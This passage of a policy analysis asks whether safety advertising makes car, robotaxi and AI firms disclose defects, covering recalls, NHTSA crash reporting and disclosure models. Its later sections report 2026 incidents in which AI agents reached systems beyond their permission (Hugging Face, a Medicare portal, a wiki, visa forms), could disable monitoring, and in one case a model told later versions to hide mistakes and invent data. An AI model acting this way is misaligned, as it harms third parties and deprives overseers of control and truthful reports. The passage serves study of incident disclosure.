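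Carmakers were hiding defects before they had crash ratings to protect. In June 1978, Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars because their fuel tanks could rupture in rear-end collisions. Ford's own crash tests had shown the weakness years earlier, and NHTSA did not publish its first crash results until October 1979. Carmakers can therefore have reasons to hide defects without ratings, though ratings could still make it more tempting. Testing this would require comparing how long highly rated and poorly rated carmakers wait once they know about a defect, but NHTSA does not collect the necessary dates.

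I think the second reading better explains the behavior of GM, Honda and probably Takata, which was competing for carmakers' contracts rather than star ratings. Toyota is harder to classify, and there is little public evidence of Hyundai's and Kia's motives. But supporters of competition need to show more than that it wasn't to blame. They predicted that these firms would disclose defects because buyers would punish silence, yet buyers of the Cobalt, the Camry and the Sonata did not know that anything was being withheld.

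### Five scandals and thousands of recalls

These five cases are a poor sample of how carmakers behave, because they became public only when somebody exposed them, and defects that were hidden successfully are missing from the record. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They studied financial misconduct at large American companies, so the fraction for safety defects could be quite different.

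Prompt recalls are also easy to overlook, because a carmaker that finds a loose bolt and fixes it within a month seldom makes the news. NHTSA counted 803 vehicle recalls in 2014. It said its investigations and enforcement had influenced 123 recalls that year, including recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment, so carmakers began at least about 85 per cent of vehicle recalls without pressure from the agency. The year was unusual because GM was searching its files after the scandal and had announced 39 recalls by mid-June.

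A high share of recalls begun by carmakers is good evidence that they often report defects before NHTSA finds them. It doesn't show that competition is the reason, because the law also required all of these companies to report. It also doesn't show that they reported promptly. NHTSA didn't know about the Cobalt's switch until GM announced the recall, so by this measure GM also counts as having come forward without being asked.

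## Robotaxis: competing on safety under a reporting order

GM could keep quiet about the Cobalt's switch for so long partly because the recall deadline starts only when the manufacturer itself decides there is a defect. Companies that build self-driving cars face a stricter rule, which since 2021 has required them to report serious crashes to NHTSA within days, even if nobody suspects a defect. These companies are also AI developers, and some advertise how safe their systems are. Their industry is the closest example of how AI developers behave when they compete on safety and have a legal duty to report.

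### What the order requires

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covers Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems. Level 2 systems steer and control speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least under some conditions. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers and usually have nobody at the wheel, depend on automated driving systems. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

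NHTSA was already getting early warning reports, but its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that these came too late for prompt follow-up and didn't show which cars had automated systems.

At first, companies had one day to report the worst crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). From May 2023 they had five days to report less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, allows five days for every serious crash. NHTSA had concluded that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often took several days to begin.

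The order applies if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report a crash if the driver took the wheel at the last moment. The table shows the current deadlines.

| What the crash involved | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days | Five days |
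| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | No report | Five days |
| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000 or the automated car hit something | No report | The 15th of the next month |

The five days start when the company hears about the crash from any source, including a news report, even if it hasn't verified the facts. It therefore can't delay its report by commissioning studies. The maximum fine is the same as for a delayed recall.

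NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of what happened. Without the narrative, a reader may learn that a car hit a fixed object at 9 miles per hour but not why.

In late 2024 Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order, according to a Reuters report summarised in Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. Reuters also reported that Tesla "despises" the order. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed it in 2025, and the current version runs until April 2028. In May 2026, after receiving 14 mostly supportive public comments, the agency decided to leave the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of data collection. The order then named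 106 companies, and NHTSA expected them to report up to about 9,100 crashes a year.

Companies were still filing reports in the autumn. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a September report from Tesla about a car in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour. One of the car's two riders later claimed to have sought medical care.

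### Cruise

In July 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, bought full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". It had already published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers.

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Bauranov recounts in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that Cruise then submitted a crash report that did not mention the dragging.

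A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported that many employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. They meant to show regulators the full video, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxis that December.

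Cruise reported promptly under the order but left out the most important fact. Because the report was false, prosecutors could charge the company over it. Cruise's advertising had also given it a reputation to protect, which fits the argument that competing on safety encourages concealment. But Cruise also had permits to lose, since California had allowed it to charge fares around the clock in San Francisco only that August. It would have had that reason to stay quiet even without the advertisements.

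### Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides more than 95 per cent of American robotaxi rides. It gives NHTSA detailed narratives that anyone can read, and it publishes its mileage and comparisons with human drivers. In one comparison, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 7.14 million miles without a human driver and estimated that injury crashes were roughly 80 per cent less frequent than with human drivers. Lin and colleagues point out that the study was possible only because Waymo had the mileage, which also means that an interested party supplied the evidence. They want independent researchers to repeat such studies where possible.

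Waymo's record on deaths is much weaker evidence of safety. By February 2026 its cars had driven 200 million miles with two deaths, which Bauranov calls somewhat better than human drivers. At the American average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had 2.2 over the same distance, so the difference could easily be chance.

The company also recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because they were hitting chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. In 2026 it recalled thousands more and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. Its cars also illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. The reporting order doesn't cover illegal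 passes without a collision, and cameras on the buses recorded many of these.

### Tesla

For most of a year, Tesla was the only company to redact the whole narrative in every crash report about its automated cars. It argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the narratives became public, because rivals could use the details to judge its progress. In May 2026 it refiled the reports with the narratives visible, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reprints them.

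Most of the news was fairly good for Tesla. In seven of the 17 crashes, another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or barely moving. Two others reflected worse on Tesla, because a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a barricade. Tesla has kept its later narratives readable, including one about a remote operator driving a car into a tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

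This fits poorly with the unraveling argument, which predicts that a company with good news will publish it. Tesla hid crashes that were mostly harmless and let critics assume the worst. The reason it gave was about competitors rather than customers, much like the argument for keeping carmakers' warranty data confidential.

Tesla is still secretive about driver-assistance crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla files about 85 per cent of the industry's driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, and redacts 99.9 per cent of the narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla also redacted the reasons in two fatal crashes in which its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. Lambert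 has identified some of the hidden crashes by slowly matching the time, city and car model in a report with local news.

Tesla advertises its driver assistance as much safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, objected to how Tesla calculated its figures. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with national figures for a broader category, crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. It also counted a crash only if the system had been on within five seconds of the crash, instead of the 30 seconds used in NHTSA's reporting order.

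NHTSA also opened an inquiry into Tesla in August 2025 because the company had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

These three companies were more open about safety data when it favoured them. Waymo publishes the mileage that makes its record look good, while Tesla publishes flattering averages and withholds the details that would let outsiders check them. Cruise published comparisons until it had a crash that undermined them. Competition may have made Waymo more open, but Waymo also needs the goodwill of cities and regulators. There is no independent crash-test rating for automated driving yet, so each company chooses how to measure its own safety. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that the agency wants to develop tests of how automated cars behave. All three companies have reported data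 under the order, although companies can still withhold or falsify the most informative part.

### Twenty crashes against five

Ranking companies on safety requires knowing how many miles each fleet drove, as well as how many crashes it reported. Suppose firm A reports 20 crashes over 10 million miles and firm B reports 5 over 1 million. B reported fewer crashes, but A looks safer because it had 2 per million miles and B had 5. Even that comparison is uncertain, because five crashes are very few. If both fleets were equally safe per mile, B would still have at least five of the 25 crashes about 7 per cent of the time by chance.

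The type of road can then reverse the ranking again:

| Roads | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 9 crashes in 9 million miles (1 per million) | None driven |
| City centre | 11 crashes in 1 million miles (11 per million) | 5 crashes in 1 million miles (5 per million) |
| All | 20 crashes in 10 million miles (2 per million) | 5 crashes in 1 million miles (5 per million) |

In the city centre, where both firms operate, B has fewer than half as many crashes per mile as A.

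The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or fleet size, and NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the data for either. Companies also differ in how many crashes they learn about. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Reuters that Tesla collects more crash data in real time than other carmakers, which could inflate its count. NHTSA also says that in earlier years some companies reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

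Estimates of how Tesla's robotaxis compare with human drivers vary with the crash rate assumed for humans. By early 2026 Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) put this at nearly four times the human rate. A week later Fortune (2026) put it at eight times, using an estimate that Americans crash once every 500,000 miles. Neither comparison is reliable, because Tesla's reports include a pedicab clipping a stopped car's mirror, which few human drivers would report.

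Counts of other AI incidents have the same problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely they use a system and how often it causes harm.

### Whether rivals learned anything

Crash reports can still be valuable if other companies use them to avoid the same failure. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and explained in a public notice that they might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay put. Seven months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning, and the barrier hooked on to it. The car also tried to pull over, pushing the barrier along and scraping five parked vehicles before it stopped.

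Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, found in NHTSA's database that in the two years since the Cruise crash, robotaxis had kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He concludes that the companies are not learning from one another. But he doesn't report how often robotaxis stopped correctly, so the mistake may have become rarer. Detecting that a car has caught on a barrier is also a different problem from detecting a person underneath it.

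Collisions with chains may be another example. One of Tesla's automated cars drove into a chain in September 2025, months after Waymo had recalled its cars for a similar fault. One collision at 6 miles per hour doesn't show that Tesla ignored the recall, and engineers may not learn much from a rival's mistake if their cars use different sensors and software. But the redactions kept Waymo and everybody else from learning about Tesla's collision until the following May.

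No company in these cases had to act on a rival's report. NHTSA can make a company recall its own cars, but Bauranov wants it to have a power like the Federal Aviation Administration's, so that when one operator has a failure, the agency could make all the others test for the same fault and fix it. For now, the agency can write to the whole industry, as it did on 8 July 2026, when it warned developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of their vehicles getting in the way of police, ambulances and firefighters, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

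## Does advertising safety make AI developers more or less likely to disclose incidents?

Cruise and Waymo both told the public that their cars were safer than human drivers. Cruise then left the worst fact out of a crash report, while Waymo publishes mileage figures that NHTSA doesn't require. Advertising safety could make a company more or less likely to disclose an incident, because it makes both the incident and a cover-up more embarrassing. A simple model with invented numbers shows when each effect is stronger.

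### When disclosure pays

Suppose an AI developer discovers that one of its models has broken into a stranger's computer. If the developer discloses this, it loses *d* in sales, legal fees and goodwill. If it says nothing and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If it says nothing and somebody exposes it, it loses *d* plus a further *c*, because customers and regulators now distrust everything else it has told them. Call the chance of exposure *p*. Silence costs *p* × (*d* + *c*) on average, so disclosure is cheaper when

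*p* > *d* ÷ (*d* + *c*)

If *d* is 100 and *c* is 150, the threshold is 100 ÷ 250, or 40 per cent. A developer that puts the chance of exposure at 30 per cent expects to lose 75 by staying quiet, which is less than the 100 it would lose by disclosing, so it stays quiet. At 50 per cent it expects to lose 125 by staying quiet, so it discloses.

Now suppose the developer has spent years advertising itself as the safe choice. An incident hurts it more than before, so *d* rises to 200. The table shows what happens if the cost of a cover-up rises a little or a lot.

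| Developer | *d* | *c* | Disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety brand | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| Safety brand, cover-up costs slightly more | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Safety brand, cover-up costs far more | 200 | 600 | 25% |

If *d* is 200 and *c* is 300, the threshold stays at 40 per cent, because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Advertising therefore encourages disclosure if it raises the cost of a cover-up by a larger proportion than the cost of the incident, and discourages it otherwise. Supporters of open safety competition assume that the cost of a cover-up rises proportionally more, while critics who point to Toyota assume the opposite. Nobody seems to have measured either cost for an AI developer.

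Safety advertising could also weaken developers' incentive to disclose incidents by attracting overly optimistic customers. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a theoretical paper, considers a small group of naive optimists who always buy as if the product were very safe. In its model, they raise profits for both safe and less safe firms and give firms less reason to disclose voluntarily. If safety advertising produces customers like these, developers have less to lose from bad safety news and less to gain from good news.

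The chance of exposure matters whether or not a developer has a safety brand. When it is 10 per cent, all three developers in the table don't disclose, and a cover-up would have to cost nine times as much as the incident to change that. At 60 per cent, all three disclose. The brand makes a difference only between 25 and 50 per cent.

That chance also varies widely between incidents. A company that finds an intruder in its systems will investigate and may trace the attack to its source. But if a model hides a mistake during training, the only evidence may be on the developer's own servers.

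A rival's disclosure can also change the calculation. Mukherjee and colleagues found that carmakers suffer a smaller stock market penalty when their recall follows another company's. If the same is true of AI incidents, and *d* falls from 100 to 60 once a rival has disclosed, the threshold for a developer without a safety brand drops from 40 to 29 per cent. Journalists will probably also ask other developers whether they have had the same problem, which raises the chance of exposure.

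The model leaves out conscience and legal duties. It treats disclosure as a yes-or-no choice, although a developer can also decide how long to wait, and it assumes that the developer knows about the incident.

### The incentive not to look

A company can avoid having bad news to disclose by not looking for it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied how a duty to disclose affects this choice. In their model, a firm doesn't know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If the law requires the firm to publish whatever it learns, investigating is worth less to it because it can't keep bad results private.

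In another invented example, a firm earns 140 if buyers know its product is safe, 80 if they know it is dangerous, and 100 if nobody knows, including the firm. The product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the firm must disclose what it finds, it earns an average of 110 after an investigation, so it will pay up to 10 to investigate.

Without the duty, the firm can publish good news and hide bad news. Buyers suspect that some silent firms are doing this, so a silent firm earns slightly less than 100, say 95. If the firm investigates, it now earns either 140 or 95, an average of 117.5. That is 22.5 more than it earns without investigating, so it would pay up to that much to investigate. If an investigation costs 15, the firm investigates only when the law lets it hide the result.

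Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure is better for information firms already have, but argue that voluntary disclosure can still leave society better off because more firms investigate and more good news reaches buyers. This is a real objection to compulsory reporting, but it has several limits.

If a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it could require both the investigation and the disclosure. Regulators already do some of this. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, though not with a heavier one. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators generally know enough to get such rules right.

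The objection also no longer applies if a firm must compensate customers for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless. Customers then have no reason to care about the risk, so they don't care whether the firm discloses it. The original problem remains under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless.

The basic model has two more limits when applied to AI. First, it assumes that information about risk affects only what buyers will pay, and that the firm can't use it to make the product safer. An AI developer needs to know how its systems misbehave in order to fix them, so it would have a reason to look even if it had to publish the results. Second, the model is about harm to customers, but Hugging Face was not an OpenAI customer deciding whether to accept a risk.

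In 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed 50 petabytes of old data, using AI to flag material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. The search found incidents that nobody outside OpenAI had linked to the company. A developer with no publicly known incident might not have searched as thoroughly.

### Who found what in 2026

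The Hugging Face case began inside OpenAI, where a team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI later conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. According to the technical report it published in August, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, more than six weeks after the team noticed the internet access, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

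Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. It published its account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI published its own, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026). OpenAI came forward quickly, within about a day of identifying its agents as the source. But Hugging Face was already investigating and had told the public about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on staying anonymous.

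The next group of disclosures concerned the tests run by Irregular. Accounts differ on whether the earliest breaches were in April or May. On 4 August, five days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI (2026) published a post about incidents that two outside testing partners had found in evaluations of its models. Meta followed a day later, and Google 44 days after that. It is unclear when the organisations whose systems the models had entered first learned of the breaches.

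Anthropic, which advertises safety more than most of its rivals, was the first of these companies to publish. That fits the idea that a cover-up would do more damage to such a company. The rest of the order fits less well, since Meta published more than six weeks before Google, even though Meta got a D+ in the Future of Life Institute's index and Google DeepMind got a C. However, the index doesn't measure advertising, and the four companies may have had different amounts to investigate.

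Notifying the victim took longest in the Medicare case. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to public and non-public files on the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found this in August, during its review, and told the government 10 to 40 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, admitted that the company should have been "a lot faster".

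| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the victim learned of it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July, with early signs in May | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April or May | Late July, according to Irregular | Unclear | Anthropic on 30 July |
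| Meta | From May | Late July, according to Irregular | Unclear | Meta on 5 August |
| Google | From May | Late July, according to Irregular | Unclear | Google on 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September, from OpenAI | Australia's prime minister in September |

The Medicare portal is the best example in the table of a developer reporting something that outsiders had apparently missed. In the model, OpenAI might have expected the incident to stay hidden if it said nothing, since nearly three months had passed without a public complaint from Australia. But by September many more people were looking for traces of its agents, and the company may have thought they would eventually find this one. At first it told only the victim. OpenAI lets organisations affected by incidents found in its review decide whether to be named, and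 otherwise publishes a general account. This protects victims from embarrassment but makes the incidents harder for outsiders to check.

### Whether one disclosure led to another

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the Hugging Face revelations "sparked a wave of admissions". This is clearly true of OpenAI, because the review that uncovered the Medicare breach was a response to the Hugging Face incident. However, both disclosures came from the same company.

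The evidence that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rivals to investigate is weaker. Anthropic, Meta and Google all published after 21 July, but Irregular's warnings would have reached them even if they had ignored the news. Irregular may have checked its own tests because of what happened at Hugging Face. In that case OpenAI's disclosure did lead to the others, through a supplier that worked for all of them. The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it.

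The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also disclosed similar incidents months after they occurred. For the breaches in Irregular's tests, much of the delay came before the developers knew about them. A long delay can therefore result from poor monitoring rather than concealment, and readers need the date of discovery to tell which.

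### The German wiki and OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI knew about the German wiki for much longer. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on the wiki, DSEwiki, an old site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

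OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, which its officials had known about, according to Reuters. It said the episode was not a security incident. That may have been an honest judgement, because there was no agreement on what an AI developer should report, and a nearly abandoned wiki matters less than a hospital or a bank. But the model also predicts that a developer would stay silent in such a case, since hardly anyone visited the site and OpenAI could reasonably have expected nobody to notice.

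OpenAI promised to publish rules for such cases and wrote on X that it was "past time" to define them, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Eleven days later it released six incident reports and a framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework covers "misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, a definition broad enough to include much of what happened on the wiki.

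Any OpenAI employee can now flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment teams then decide whether to investigate and whether to tell the public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may involve notifying third parties, have no fixed deadline.

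OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have fallen into the group with no deadline. The framework, which nobody outside the company can enforce, is therefore strictest about incidents that stay inside the company and most flexible when an outsider has been harmed. OpenAI has good reason to take longer over those, since a hasty report could expose a victim's weaknesses to other attackers. It may issue a preliminary notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay the details on legal or security grounds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

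The six reports show how much sooner OpenAI would disclose incidents under the new deadlines. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered several of the cases: the most recent on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and at least two others on 25 May, nearly four months before. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report.

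These reports are also the best evidence that developers sometimes disclose what outsiders could not have found. In one case, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, wrote notes telling its later selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data. OpenAI found such notes in about 2 per cent of the model's internal summaries, which customers and rivals could not have searched. The model of disclosure can explain this report only if publishing it did OpenAI little harm. That may be the case, because the incident had no outside victim and reporting it made OpenAI look diligent.

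OpenAI announced the framework a day after the wiki story embarrassed it, which suggests that exposure still played a part. Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research, told Axios that the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no formal standard and it wanted to help set one. But the researchers who exposed one incident may have led the company to disclose several others they didn't know about.

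The company has not applied the idea of fixed deadlines to notifying victims. On 13 October a Singaporean minister said his country and others had asked AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Lehane promised to contact affected organisations as soon as OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred, but he named no deadline. He said governments disagree about how much the company should investigate before telling them, and that they should set the deadlines themselves. OpenAI still decides when its promise to notify takes effect, much as a carmaker decides when it has found a safety defect.

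### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about how safely it worked. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it. A judge may still reject the allegations.

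Bonta's case shows how safety advertising could make a cover-up legally riskier. One of his two claims relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits fraudulent business practices, and he calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also accuses the company of missing or ignoring warning signs while assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls. It would be harder to accuse a developer of deception if it had never made such promises.

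But the suit could also make disclosure riskier. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". He also cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company might conclude that a developer is safer not counting its incidents, because then it has no total to give a prosecutor. Polinsky and Shavell describe this danger.

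Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins mainly because of what the company disclosed, other developers will have reason to say less, whereas a win based mainly on misleading promises will give them reason to promise less or disclose more. A judgment might well rest on both grounds.

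The civil penalties alone are small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations and held both named defendants liable for all of them, the total would be $400,000. The court could instead count violations another way, such as one per misleading statement. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take any profits it made through misconduct, and those remedies could cost far more.

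### Rivalry, regulators, staff and outsiders

The 2026 incidents came to light more through outsiders than through rivalry between developers. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, a supplier warned the developers about the breaches in its tests, and independent researchers found the posts on the wiki. According to The Standard, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository, only after third parties had reported it. No developer appears to have uncovered a competitor's incident, just as no rival carmaker took apart a Cobalt and advertised what it found.

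Rivalry may have affected how quickly companies published. OpenAI's post about its testing partners and Meta's disclosure both came within a week of Anthropic's. None of them would have wanted to be the last to admit a shared problem, especially while businesses were deciding whose agents to trust. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also criticised firms at the Dreamforce conference that say they will be responsible only if other companies are. This was competition to look more responsible, but it came after the incidents had become public.

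OpenAI also had investors to consider. The Financial Express presents the framework as part of the company's preparations for a delayed public share sale. Investors lose money if a scandal breaks after they buy, so they may care about hidden incidents even if OpenAI's customers do not. Their concern could affect disclosure much as competition for customers would, without customers having to compare developers' safety records.

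State and federal officials also pressed for disclosure. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Later, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that reporting incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says it is unclear how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that didn't report.

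In an unusual disclosure described in the same article, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and one more in May. The department processed none of them. Anthropic also published a report on several incidents but did not name the systems involved. Its safety brand did not prevent disclosure in this case, but the company gave the government more detail than it gave its customers.

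In the earlier incidents, an OpenAI team saw warning signs in May and officials knew about the wiki, but the public heard about both only after outsiders had found something. No employee is known to have taken evidence of these incidents to a regulator, as Kim Gwang-ho did at Hyundai. OpenAI's framework gives employees a formal way to raise a case, but the company decides whether to publish it.

In November OpenAI signed agreements giving four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some of its internal models and systems. Apollo will see training data, behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, and records of when the company stepped in. In the model, this access raises the chance of exposure, including for some incidents that leave no trace outside the company. The size of the increase depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. Goodfire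 will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI says the arrangement supports its commitments under the White House accord, so competition was not the only reason.

Even OpenAI's comparison with cars has little to do with competition. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have likened AI safeguards to better roads and enforcement of seat belt and traffic laws. The passage the L.A. Times quotes doesn't mention crash-test ratings.

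The record is too short to isolate the effect of advertising safety. Nearly all the disclosures came after July, when journalists, governments and rivals were watching the same few companies, so their effects overlap. Anthropic has the strongest safety brand, but it also differs from the others in size, management and the number of breaches it had to explain. The record also omits any incidents that developers have hidden, so the industry may look more open than it is.

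The breaches in Irregular's tests come closest to an experiment, because four competitors received similar bad news from the same supplier at about the same time. But Irregular knew about every breach, and each developer could guess that others had received a similar warning. All four therefore faced a high chance of exposure, and Google still said nothing in public for seven weeks. Testing whether a safety brand makes a developer more candid would require data on incidents that only the developer could have revealed, including those it never disclosed.

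## Industry conditions that favour open safety competition

Older industries have a longer record to study than the AI incidents of 2026. Carmakers advertise their crash ratings, airlines hardly mention safety, and nuclear operators share their grades only with one another. Six conditions help explain these differences, and they suggest which AI failures open competition could reduce more effectively than an agreement not to compete would.

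### Six conditions

Safety competition works best when buyers bear the harm themselves. Suppose a safety feature costs 30 per customer and prevents harm worth 50. If all of that harm would fall on the customer, a firm can charge for the feature and gain sales. If 10 would fall on the customer and 40 on strangers, a self-interested customer will pay at most 10, even with better information, so the firm leaves the feature out.

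Buyers also need to see the difference in safety before they pay. A safer product usually costs more to make. If customers can't tell that it is safer, the firm has to absorb the extra cost, which puts it at a disadvantage to careless rivals.

Open safety competition requires failures to be frequent enough to compare firms, because a safety rating is only a prediction until someone checks it against results in use. When failures are rare, sharing incident data becomes more valuable. If each of ten firms sees a particular warning sign once in ten years, any one of them may take it for a fluke, but a shared database would record about one a year.

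A careful firm wins customers from a careless rival that has an accident, unless the accident frightens buyers away from the whole industry. In that case, the careful firm earns less from being careful and has more reason to help its rival avoid the accident, as in the two-firm example with a large loss of trust.

Competing firms don't hand improvements to one another, so a safety fix spreads only if rivals can copy it without learning how to make the rest of the product. A carmaker can buy a competitor's car, cut it open and see where steel was added. If a fix would reveal trade secrets, its inventor will guard it, and only that firm's customers will benefit. But easy copying also weakens the incentive to invent fixes, because a firm gains less from one if it expects rivals to catch up quickly.

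Finally, an independent body must test products and detect failures, because firms that advertise safety have a reason to exaggerate it. Industries with a norm against competing on safety also need an outside check, but nuclear operators can do much of the inspecting themselves because none of them uses the results to win customers.

### Why airlines rarely advertise safety

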